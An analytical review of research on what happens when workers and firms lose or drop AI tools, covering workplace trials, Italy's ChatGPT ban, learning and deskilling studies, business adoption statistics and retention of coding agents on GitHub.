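$$\text{saving for regular users} = \frac{\text{average saving}}{\text{rise in share of regular users}} = \frac{1.29}{0.36} \approx 3.6 \text{ hours}$$

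The method assumes that a licence saved no time for anyone else. If occasional users saved a little too, 3.6 hours is too high.

Copilot did not shorten meetings, although workers used it there more than anywhere else. Time in meetings rose by about five minutes a week, though this may be due to chance. The estimate is precise enough that a reduction of more than a minute a week is unlikely.

Dillon and colleagues think the difference arises because people can deal with their own inbox however they like, but shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to agree. The typical worker had only one close colleague with Copilot. Workers who had more close colleagues with Copilot did not change their meetings any more than others did, but the trial could not test the explanation well because even in those workers' teams only 37% of close colleagues had a licence.

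The new email habits would be easy to reverse. Workers evidently needed little time to learn them, since the time saving appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the trial. Almost nobody had yet made complementary investments, so a firm that cancelled its licences would lose the saved hours but would not have to restore old meetings or job descriptions.

The share of licence holders using Copilot each week peaked at 55% soon after they received access, then fell as the novelty wore off and held at about 37% in the last two months. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one employer to 75% at another. A worker's firm explained 26% of the variation in use, while the worker's earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 12%. Dillon and colleagues could not observe what the firms did differently, but training and management are likely reasons. If so, use could fall in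 a firm that merely stops encouraging it.

### Customer service agents who used AI more over time

In customer service, the trend went the other way. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a four-week trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in January and February 2024. Alibaba gave 2,895 of 5,940 agents, all in their first year, an assistant that ran on its Qwen models. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and solution for each customer's problem. Agents could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

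Use varied widely, with 17.9% of the agents never using a suggestion and 6.2% using one in every chat. Average use rose over the four weeks, mainly because agents sent more suggestions unedited. The share they edited stayed about the same.

Agents may have learned to trust a useful tool, or they may have stopped checking it. One comparison supports the second explanation. The lowest-rated fifth of agents used a suggestion in 40% of chats where the assistant's diagnosis matched the one they finally recorded, and in 37% of chats where it did not. For the highest-rated fifth, the figures were 20% and 16%. Neither group was much less likely to use a suggestion when the assistant had probably misdiagnosed the problem.

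The assistant cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% and raised ratings by 0.04 on a five-point scale. It did not change how often customers came back with the same problem. Among the highest-rated fifth of agents, ratings fell by 0.28 and slightly more customers came back, perhaps because these agents switched between chats more often.

The reported gain of 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth of agents is almost exactly how much their ratings rose between the two months. If the assistant caused that whole gain, equally low-rated agents without it would not have improved at all. That would be surprising, because people selected for a bad month usually do better in the next one. Part of the gain may therefore be ordinary recovery.

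Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer service agents and found that their use of an AI assistant grew over time. The data start in 2020, and the assistant ran on a version of GPT-3, a much weaker model than those behind ChatGPT. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. At first, agents with more than a year's service followed 30% of its suggestions and those with under three months followed 37%, but the groups converged within five months. The most skilled agents increased their use as quickly as the rest, even though the quality of their work fell slightly.

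Growing use is therefore weak evidence that a tool is helping the people who use it. The contrast with Copilot is probably due to differences between the jobs, since an agent's AI assistant suggests answers to problems that come up many times a day, while an office worker has to think of something to ask Copilot.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, citing privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded. Researchers used the interruption to compare Italian software developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, with developers in nearby countries that had no ban.

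Within weeks of the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that output had fallen by about 50% for two working days. They later replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, instead found a 6.4% fall over the whole ban.

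| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | Kreitmeir and Raschky, replacement | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time after the ban began | Two working days, then the next three | Four working days | The four-week ban and four weeks after it |
| Main measure | Whether a developer released software that day | Whether a developer did any productive work that day | Projects started, code saved and changes proposed |
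| Main result | About 50% lower for two days | No systematic change for experienced developers | 6.4% lower |

The 50% figure refers to releases, the finished versions of a program that developers publish for others to install, not to total work. On a given day, about 2.4% of developers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. A team can delay a release for two days without writing less code, and these developers' total activity and code submissions showed no clear change. Developers who listed no organisation were unaffected on every measure.

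The fall in releases could be due to chance. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures in each of two groups, and only one of the eight results was clearly different from zero. If the ban had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about a third.

Bonabi and colleagues counted more kinds of work over a longer period, so their 6.4% is the better estimate of what developers lost. It doesn't contradict the first paper, because a loss that size could easily go unnoticed in a few days of noisy data. They also found that Italians took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code and discussing problems rose by 9.6%.

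The studies disagree about whether ChatGPT helps beginners. In their replacement paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to do some productive work in the first two days of the ban. Bonabi and colleagues found that less experienced developers gained the most output from having ChatGPT. Perhaps beginners wrote more of their own code at first and then got stuck more often in later weeks, but neither study tested this.

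#### What evasion does to the estimates

Italians could get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs and use of Tor, a similar tool, rose after the ban. They suggested that developers had published fewer releases because they were busy restoring their access. If so, the 50% drop reflects time spent getting around the ban, and output recovered quickly because developers got ChatGPT back, so the recovery doesn't show that they could manage without it.

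Evasion, by contrast, makes the 6.4% understate the loss among developers who were cut off, because those who kept using ChatGPT lost little and pull the average towards zero. If 40% of developers used ChatGPT and a quarter of those evaded the ban, for example, only 30% would have lost access, and each would have lost about 21% of their output (6.4/0.3). Bonabi and colleagues argue that evasion was too rare to matter much. The search data do not settle the question, because they cover the whole population and do not measure how many developers got around the ban.

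Switching to another tool hides the loss in the same way. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code as a developer types, stayed available throughout, so the 6.4% measures the effect of losing one chatbot rather than all AI tools.

The ban also temporarily pushed developers away from AI, and some might have discovered that they preferred to work without it, as a few commuters discovered a better route during the two-day London Underground strike. But GitHub records code, not chatbot use, so these studies cannot show whether anyone stayed away from ChatGPT after the ban.

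### Outages and four days without AI

The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours. In September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it by running a test. During outages, agents had to answer customers without its suggestions, which showed what they could do alone.

Agents who had used the assistant for one month handled chats hardly any faster during an outage than before they had it. After three months, agents were clearly faster even during outages. The improvement came from agents who had followed many of the assistant's suggestions, while those who had mostly ignored them were no faster during outages than before they had it.

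So the agents had learned something from the assistant, though how much is less certain. Chats during outages appeared to be 15–25% shorter than before the assistant arrived, compared with 10–15% shorter when it was working. Losing the suggestions is unlikely to have made agents faster, so outages probably happened to coincide with easier chats. This makes the size of the effect less credible than its pattern over time.

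In a much smaller study, *"Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!"*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent chatbot users in South Korea to give up chatbots for four working days and keep diaries. Ten people completed the study. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer and a private English teacher.

Most participants adapted by doing less. They put off tasks until the study was over, accepted rougher writing or gave up on searches that took too long. Several disliked having to ask colleagues for help, although two found the help better than a chatbot's. They also felt they understood their work better and that it was more their own.

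Ten volunteers cannot show how common these reactions are. One said she would not have taken part if programming work had been due, so the study probably missed the people who would have struggled most. Participants also knew when the study would end, so they could easily put tasks off until then. Someone who lost AI permanently could not postpone everything, and might suffer more at first but then learn to cope.

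The participants also described pressure from others. One engineering student's professor had told him to use a chatbot to get paperwork over with. People in that position might keep using AI even if they would rather work without it, because others expect the speed it makes possible.

### Learning and dependence

The effect of taking AI away depends partly on how using it has changed the person. Suppose someone writes 10 reports a week unaided and 14 with AI, then loses it after a year. If they now write 12, they have learned from the tool and kept half of the gain. If they write 8, they have become dependent on it, and losing it reduces their output by six reports a week even though it had added only four.

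Dependence on AI makes people more likely to keep using it because stopping is harder, whereas gaining skills from it makes stopping easier because they need it less. AI use could therefore fade because people had learned well from it, and they would keep the benefit. Continued use alone does not show whether people have become dependent or gained skills.

To tell them apart, researchers need to test AI users without the AI and compare them with similar people who never had it. Most such trials use students or online volunteers and last less than an hour.

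#### Students who study with a chatbot

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group was allowed to use AI and had a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o, and about 70% of that group used AI. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and returned a week later to take another test and write another essay, also without AI.

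On the first test, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they scored 3.9 points higher. The lead shrank by nearly half in points but by only a quarter in standard deviations (from 0.28 to 0.21). Standard deviations measure the lead relative to the spread of students' scores, which was smaller on the second test, so there is no single correct figure for how much of the gain lasted. Graders also rated the AI group's later essays 0.24 standard deviations higher than the others' essays.

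Whether students kept an advantage seemed to depend on how they used AI. Contractor and Reyes used chat records to class 61% of users as working with the chatbot, mostly by asking it to explain things. These students kept an advantage a week later. Another 9% had the chatbot do the work for them. Their first essays received better grades than those of students without AI, but their unaided essays a week later did not. Another 27% did both and kept an advantage on the tests.

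The contrast is plausible, but this trial is weak evidence for it. If about half of the 211 students were in the AI group, only about seven had the chatbot do the work. Students also chose how to use the chatbot, and those who handed over the writing may already have been less interested in the topic.

An earlier trial did assign the type of help at random. Bastani and colleagues (2025), whom Contractor and Reyes cite, gave Turkish high school students GPT-4 for maths practice. Students with the ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower on an unaided exam than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave teachers' hints instead of answers largely removed the loss. Both trials suggest that people learn from AI when they still have to do the thinking, and the Turkish one shows that using AI can also leave them worse off than practising without it.

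#### Adults at work

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) tested 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Participants answered an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that used GPT-4.1. Right afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI.

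The assistant raised scores on the email by 1.24 standard deviations for people with less education and 0.83 for people with more. On the unaided questions, less educated people who had used the assistant still scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. The difference among more educated people was smaller and may have been due to chance. The two tasks measured different things, but roughly a seventh of the less educated group's gain remained without the assistant.

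Heavy users of the assistant wrote good emails whether or not they worked hard. They did much better on the unaided questions if they had put in sustained effort. As with the American students, nobody was assigned to work hard, so the hard workers may simply have been more able.

Results for professionals are mixed. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools did substantially worse on an unaided test. Contractor and Reyes summarise another trial, in which practice with an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Experience may help the senior lawyers notice what is good about a draft. But in customer service, the least experienced agents gained most from AI, and some of that gain lasted when the AI was down.

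The agents may have learned because they saw within seconds how a customer responded to a suggested reply, and soon faced a similar problem again. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay gets neither this practice nor an immediate response.

### Creative work after a week with ChatGPT

Using AI can also change people in ways that are not improvements. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 61 students in Beijing do two creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, each day for a week. On days two to six, 31 students had GPT-4 and the other 30 worked without it. On day seven everyone worked without it, and they did one more task a month after the experiment.

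GPT-4 made a large difference while people could use it. On day six, the total novelty score for lists of uses averaged 39.8 with GPT-4 and 14.8 without it. On day seven, when GPT-4 was no longer available, the averages were 17.6 and 13.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that creativity returned to its normal level.

On day seven, the former ChatGPT users still gave more useful solutions to a product design problem, and a month later their ideas were more novel in one analysis. The trial used so many measures that one or two such differences could arise by chance. But with only 61 people, it could also miss a modest lasting benefit, so it shows only that most of the boost disappeared.

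The similarity among the students' ideas lasted longer. Liu and colleagues used a language model to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Before the experiment, the two groups scored 0.35 and 0.36. A month after it, when nobody was using ChatGPT, the students who had used it scored 0.39 and the others 0.33. The former users may have picked up ChatGPT's typical ways of approaching such a question.

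This last result comes from a single task, listing uses for a sponge, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, withdrawing AI from a writing team or a design studio would not immediately restore the variety of its earlier work. Counting AI users would not reveal this effect, because the count would fall to zero the day AI was withdrawn.

### Doctors' unaided detection of growths

The best-known evidence of lost skill concerns experienced doctors. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using image recognition AI that points out suspicious growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

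Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterward, according to HMP Global Learning Network. That fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) means they found adenomas in about one fewer patient in every 17.

The clinics did not randomly choose which doctors would get AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. A comparison with clinics that became equally busy but did not adopt AI would help separate the two explanations.

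Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had years of practice and still examined almost half of their patients without AI, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have grown used to waiting for the computer to point one out. A lapse of attention might disappear within days if the clinics withdrew the AI, while a loss of skill would require retraining. Budzyń and colleagues measured the doctors' performance on days without AI but not after a lasting withdrawal, so how quickly they would recover is unknown.

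The fall is also much smaller than in the models of skill erosion described earlier, where workers who rely fully on AI can lose almost all their skill within months. Regular unaided practice may protect the clinicians. A fall of a fifth in detection would still be serious for patients, whatever its cause.

### What short trials cannot show

Most of these experiments ended before the slower mechanisms could take effect. The Copilot trial lasted six months, and none of the experiments tested people more than about a month after taking AI away. Nobody had time to redesign a department, dismiss the staff who knew the old method or move to a job that depends on AI, all of which would make going back harder.

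Short trials are also poor at detecting the loss of skills that take years to build. The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas before they had AI. A trainee who starts with it may never reach the same level, and only a study that follows trainees for years could show whether this happens. AI might also help people build skills. Having used the tool barely helped agents during outages at first, but after three months they had learned something from it.

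Longer comparisons are hard to maintain because employers rarely withhold a tool that seems to work from a control group. Alibaba gave its assistant to all agents the day after the trial ended, so there were no longer similar agents without it to serve as a comparison. Firms that are about to cut spending on AI could run the opposite trial by ending licences for a random half of users first and following both groups for a year.

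Such a trial would also measure whether people choose to work without AI, which most of the others do not. Testing people without AI shows only how well they can work alone. Students who learned more with ChatGPT may go on using it for every essay, and a developer who works just as well without AI may still find working with it more pleasant.

The chatbots and assistants in these trials, which range from a GPT-3 system in 2020 to GPT-4.1 in late 2025, are also out of date. Most of them produced drafts, answers or suggestions that a person then had to read and use, which gave people a chance to learn. People can learn much less from a model that completes a day's work by itself, so these trials may overstate how much people will learn from newer AI and understate how dependent on it they will become.

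## How widely AI is used and how long users keep it

Trials show how people work with and without AI, but not how many use it in ordinary jobs or how many stop using it. Estimates of AI use in American business at the end of 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%, partly because they measured different things.

| Measure | Late 2025 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | 18% | 25% (two weeks to 1 November 2026) |
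| Employees whose firm did so (Census Bureau) | 32% | – |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | – |
| Employees whose firm uses AI, according to executives | 78% | – |
| Ramp customers that pay for AI | 45% | 56.8% (October 2026, by a new method) |

### Who counts as a user

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. From December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% said they had, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share has since reached 25.0%, according to the consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. This figure counts each firm equally, and more than half of American firms have fewer than five employees.

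*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure with two others. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which polls individuals, 41% of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for their job. The Survey of Business Uncertainty polls executives and weights each firm by its number of employees. By that measure, 78% of employees worked at a firm that used some form of AI, and 54% at a firm that used language models.

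Weighting matters because large firms use AI more. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers. By early October 2026, 40.7% of them used AI, compared with about 23% of firms with fewer than 50 employees, according to averages calculated by Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Combining Willison's rates with the size distribution that Allen reports gives two different totals from the same answers:

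$$\text{share of firms} = 0.95(23) + 0.026(27.9) + 0.015(33.5) + 0.009(40.7) \approx 23\%$$

$$\text{share of employees} = 0.266(23) + 0.076(27.9) + 0.097(33.5) + 0.562(40.7) \approx 34\%$$

The Census Bureau's own employment-weighted figure for late 2025 was 32%, so weighting explains only about 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. Allen thinks such differences in who is counted are the main reason the estimates disagree, but the other explanations Allen gives probably matter more. Firms answering the Bureau's survey may count only substantial uses, and executives may feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI.

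The Census figures may also be too low. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms where at least some workers used AI in their tasks employed 41% of the workforce. The population survey found that 41% of workers used AI themselves. Both could be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used AI, which is implausible. The person who fills in the Census form probably does not know about, or does not count, some of their colleagues' chatbot use.

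Ramp, a corporate spending platform, counts a customer as an adopter if it pays for an AI product in a given month. Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) reports that 50.4% of customers did so in March 2026, up from 35% a year earlier. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that payment data miss free tools and AI features built into other software. It also describes Ramp's figure for September 2026 as covering "all businesses", but the figure covers only Ramp's customers. Companies that use a spending platform are probably more willing than most to buy new software.

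*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), puts Ramp's latest figure at 56.8% for October 2026. This is not directly comparable with the March figure because Ramp changed its method in June to capture more spending by large companies. Under the old method, 32.3% of Ramp's customers paid OpenAI in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Under the new method, the April share works out to about 39.6%, based on figures in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* Some of the apparent growth since March may therefore come from the change in method.

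### Two changes of wording

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) notes that the reported rate of AI use rose from about 10% to about 18% when the Census Bureau broadened its question from production to all business functions on 17 November 2025. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question but should answer yes to the new one.

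The size of the jump varied by industry, as one would expect. Allen reports that the rate rose by 159% in manufacturing, where office uses of AI are clearly separate from production, but by only 47% in professional services, where writing and analysis are often the product itself.

Comparing figures from before and after the wording changed makes growth look much too fast. Going from about 10% in autumn 2025 to 25% a year later would be an increase of 150%. Under the new wording alone, Kent Applied's table shows a rise from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, an increase of 42%.

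The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026 to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI. Willison wondered whether the new name would confuse respondents. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change seems to have made little difference to the total.

### How deeply firms and workers use AI

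A firm that writes one advertisement a fortnight with a chatbot counts as an adopter, just like a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. To tell them apart, the Census Bureau added questions about 15 business functions to its survey in the winter of 2025–26. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that 65% of firms limited it to three or fewer kinds of worker task, such as writing or searching for information. In 66% of firms that used AI, it supplemented people's work without replacing any of it.

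Wide use of AI is a rough sign of complementary investment, because a firm that uses it in ten functions has probably trained staff and rearranged some of their work. But a single chatbot subscription can serve ten functions without any reorganisation, so the Bureau also asked about training, changes to workflows and purchases of new technology. Firms that had invested more in these ways tended to perform better commercially, though successful firms may have more money to spend on AI. Firms that had invested more were also more likely to have cut jobs because of AI. Workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no clear link to job cuts after adjusting for the other measures.

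Most firms that use AI therefore seem to have made few changes that would be hard to reverse. If AI only helps with a task, the people who did the task before are still there and can do it without AI. The models of switching costs and complementary investment predict that such firms could stop easily, but continuing also costs little. The median Ramp customer spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026. A firm may not bother to cancel so small a bill even after its staff have lost interest and stopped using AI.

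Individual use is also light. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. The executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow" because in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use AI. People doing very similar work make different choices, so something besides the nature of the work must affect who uses AI. Daily use is growing quickly, however. Gallup's figure for August 2026 was double the 8% of workers that Allen cites from Gallup for mid-2025.

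AI spending is concentrated in very few firms. In October 2026, the top 1% of Ramp's customers spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month, more than 600 times as much as the median firm. Kharazian calculates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Most of these businesses are technology, finance and technical service companies backed by venture capital. If a few hundred such firms cut back, total spending could fall sharply while the share of firms using AI barely changed.

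Even heavy use seems to depend on staff being at work. Kharazian (2026) reports in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that Sunday's share of the tokens businesses used in a week fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The later figure is close to Sunday's share of ordinary card payments, and Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. The evidence suggests this but doesn't prove it, since a fully automatic customer service system would also be quieter on days when fewer customers write in.

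### Dips and pauses that did not last

The Census Bureau contacts each firm in its sample every 12 weeks, so it could count the firms that stop using AI. But the adoption rates it publishes are net figures, which show a decline only when more firms stop using AI than start.

Between June and September 2025, the share of firms with more than 250 employees that used AI fell from 14% to 12%, according to Gizmodo's *AI Use at Large Companies Is in Decline, Census Bureau Says*. Some commentators took this as a sign that AI was a fad. But only about 2% of responses to the Census Bureau survey, or roughly 440 in a typical survey, come from firms that large. A rate of 13% among 440 firms has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Averaging six surveys, as Willison does, cuts the margin to just over one point, so a two-point fall is close to the smallest change the survey can detect.

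The dip did not lead to a lasting decline. Under the broader wording, the AI use rate for large firms rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October. This rise does not prove that the firms that stopped using AI in 2025 started again, because other firms may have replaced them. It is also unclear whether AI use in producing goods and services recovered, because the Bureau stopped asking about it separately in its main question.

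Ramp's data show similar pauses. In June 2025, Mousicos (2025), in *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off*, reported that growth had stalled after ten months. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) reported that adoption was flat again that November, at 45%, and attributed the pause to the fading effect of earlier model improvements. Adoption passed 50% four months later. If better models restart growth each time it stalls, a flat month is weak evidence that a practice has reached its limit.

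### Lower spending does not mean less use

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that median spending per employee among Ramp's top 1% of customers fell 9.7% in August 2026, from $7,976 to $7,205. New adoption also slowed, with Anthropic gaining 0.34 percentage points and OpenAI only 0.09.

Part of the fall in spending may have come from how Ramp collects its data. Late transactions had raised its July estimate from about $7,400 to about $8,000. August's first estimate was only about 3% below July's first, so the fall might shrink once August's late transactions arrived. Engineers' August holidays may also have reduced spending. By October the figure was $10,200, up 9% in a month, so the decline either reversed or was smaller than it first looked.

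Falling prices were another cause. Spending is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so a firm can spend less while using more. The 41% fall in the average price between March and September works out at about 8% a month, which alone could explain most of a 9.7% fall in spending. Prices then fell by another 21% in about a month, while customers' token spending rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October. If those figures cover roughly the same period, businesses bought about 28% more tokens:

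$$\frac{\text{change in spending}}{\text{change in price}} \approx \frac{1.01}{0.79} \approx 1.28$$

Customers caused part of the price fall by moving to cheaper models. Some companies told Ramp that they were still using AI but had made a standard model the default for all staff because it worked well enough and cost less. The most advanced models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% by September.

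Kharazian expects competition to push prices down further, so a sudden price increase looks unlikely to drive users away. The heaviest users may still cut back, because their bills are large enough for a finance department to question. Engineering departments accounted for 72% of the spending on those bills that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer service's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, which may mean that more firms are building AI into their own systems.

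### How long software projects keep coding agents

The most direct evidence of users stopping their use of AI comes from software development. Many projects on GitHub use automated routines called *workflows*, which run when someone changes the code or reports a problem. A workflow can call a coding agent, an AI system that reviews the change or sorts the reports. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) searched the workflow histories of nearly 197,000 active repositories (the folders where projects store their code) and found agents in 6,345 of them.

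They estimate that 10% of repositories lose their agents within a month of adopting them, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. These figures come from a *survival curve*, which shows the share of adopters still using something after a given time. The difficulty in drawing one is that a project that adopted an agent last week has had no chance to keep it for a year. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, calculates the retention rate for each period from only those projects still under observation, then multiplies the rates together:

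$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $S(t)$ is retention after time $t$, $n_i$ is the number of projects still using an agent and under observation just before time $t_i$, and $d_i$ is the number that remove it then. Suppose 100 projects adopt an agent and 10 remove it in the first month. Another 30 of the 100 adopted it only a month ago, so their second month has not yet been observed. Of the remaining 60, six remove it in the second month. Estimated retention after two months is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Counting 16 removals among 100 projects would give 84%, because that treats all 30 recent adopters as keeping the agent through the second month.

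The same problem affects the real data. When Ogenrwot and colleagues collected them in October 2026, 72.5% of the repositories that had ever used an agent still had one. That share is higher than the estimated one-year retention of 56% because many of the projects had adopted their agents recently.

The curve also shows that the risk of removal falls over time. About 10% of projects remove their agents in the first month. About 6% of the remaining projects do so in each of the next two months, and 4% in each month for the rest of the year. The early removals are consistent with people trying a tool and dropping it when they find it useless. But if that were the only cause, the curve would flatten once everyone had formed an opinion, and it was still falling after a year.

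#### Removal may mean replacement

A project that swaps one detected agent for another still counts as having kept one, but other replacements look like abandonment. An organisation may move its agents into a shared workflow stored elsewhere, or its developers may run agents on their own computers, where the study could not see them. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 33 repositories belonging to the software company Pulumi removed their Copilot setup files together, and 32 repositories for the R programming language stopped on the same day. Such groups probably reflect a few central decisions rather than dozens of projects separately becoming dissatisfied.

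Other features of the data make retention look too high. A file that calls an agent counts even if the workflow never runs, and the one-month figure leaves out 174 repositories that removed their agents on the day they added them. The researchers also checked a sample of the detected shell commands, one of the ways a workflow can start an agent, and confirmed only 82% as real uses.

The study does not compare AI workflows with ordinary ones. Developers change their tools often, and if they also remove 40% of non-AI workflows within a year, a 44% loss would mostly reflect ordinary turnover. The curve measures retention, not persistence, because nobody knows which projects adopted agents under pressure or whether that pressure had ended. It does show that projects often add an agent as a trial, so the number that have ever tried one is much higher than the number that will keep it.

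### Changing supplier while keeping AI

Suppose 100 firms buy AI from one supplier, and a year later 25 have moved to a rival and 5 have stopped using AI. The supplier has kept 70% of its customers, but 95% of the firms still use AI. A supplier's falling market share is therefore poor evidence that a practice is fading.

Business customers have changed suppliers quickly. Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers rose from 7.9% in April 2025 to 34.4% in April 2026, when it overtook OpenAI, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*. Part of the gain came from firms buying AI for the first time. By February 2026, Anthropic was winning about 70% of these firms when it competed with OpenAI for them. Kharazian, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, describes the cost of switching between the two companies' models as minimal, so Anthropic could lose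 its lead just as quickly.

Many firms pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8) paid both. That is half of those that paid for AI. Earlier in the year, under Ramp's old method, Kharazian (2026) put the overlap at 16%, up from 8% a year before. Kharazian thought different teams might prefer different models, or firms might be testing a second supplier before choosing one. If they are testing, many contracts will end without any reduction in AI use.

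### Whether remote work prepared firms for AI

Complementary investments can also carry over from one technology to the next. A firm that bought laptops, moved its records online and learned to manage people remotely during the pandemic might find AI easier to adopt. Schubert (2025), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, tested this with nearly all online job ads in the US from 2010 to September 2024.

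Firms that hired more remote workers also advertised more jobs involving generative AI, but this alone is weak evidence that remote work increased AI use. Jobs that people can do on a computer at home are often jobs that AI can help with, and firms that like new technology may adopt both remote work and AI. Schubert therefore looked for *instruments*, factors that made firms offer more remote work but should have affected their AI use only through remote work.

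One instrument was competition for staff, because a firm whose local rivals could easily offer home working was under pressure to offer it too. The other was commuting time, because workers value working from home more where commutes are long. Neither pressure matters much to a firm whose staff must be on site, so Schubert multiplied each by the share of the firm's own jobs that people could do from home. All these measures date from before the pandemic. Schubert also adjusted for each part of the instruments separately, and for industry, education, earlier hiring of technical staff and how exposed the firm's jobs were to AI.

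Schubert estimates that 10 percentage points more remote work raised the share of a firm's job advertisements asking for generative AI skills by at least 0.6 percentage points. This is a large effect, since only 0.3–0.4% of all advertisements mentioned generative AI in 2024. The two instruments gave similar results, but both compare firms in different cities that have many computer-based jobs, and firms in big cities with long commutes may also find it easier to recruit AI specialists. If so, both instruments would overstate the effect in the same way, so their agreement would do little to confirm the estimate.

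#### The effect of AI on remote hiring

Schubert also studied the opposite effect, comparing the tenth of firms most exposed to generative AI with a weighted mix of other firms whose remote hiring had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, the remote share of the exposed firms' job postings fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group, or about 19% of its earlier level of 18.2%. UCLA Anderson Review describes this as a 19% decline in remote postings, but the figure refers to their share of all postings. The number of remote postings fell by more, because total postings also fell.

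The timing raises doubts about whether AI caused this. The gap opened in the last quarter of 2022, but ChatGPT appeared only a month before that quarter ended, and few firms could have redesigned their hiring so quickly. Technology companies, which had hired many remote workers, were also beginning large layoffs for other reasons. The share of advertisements mentioning AI rose by only 0.2 points more at the exposed firms than in the comparison group, which seems small compared with a 3.4-point fall in remote jobs.

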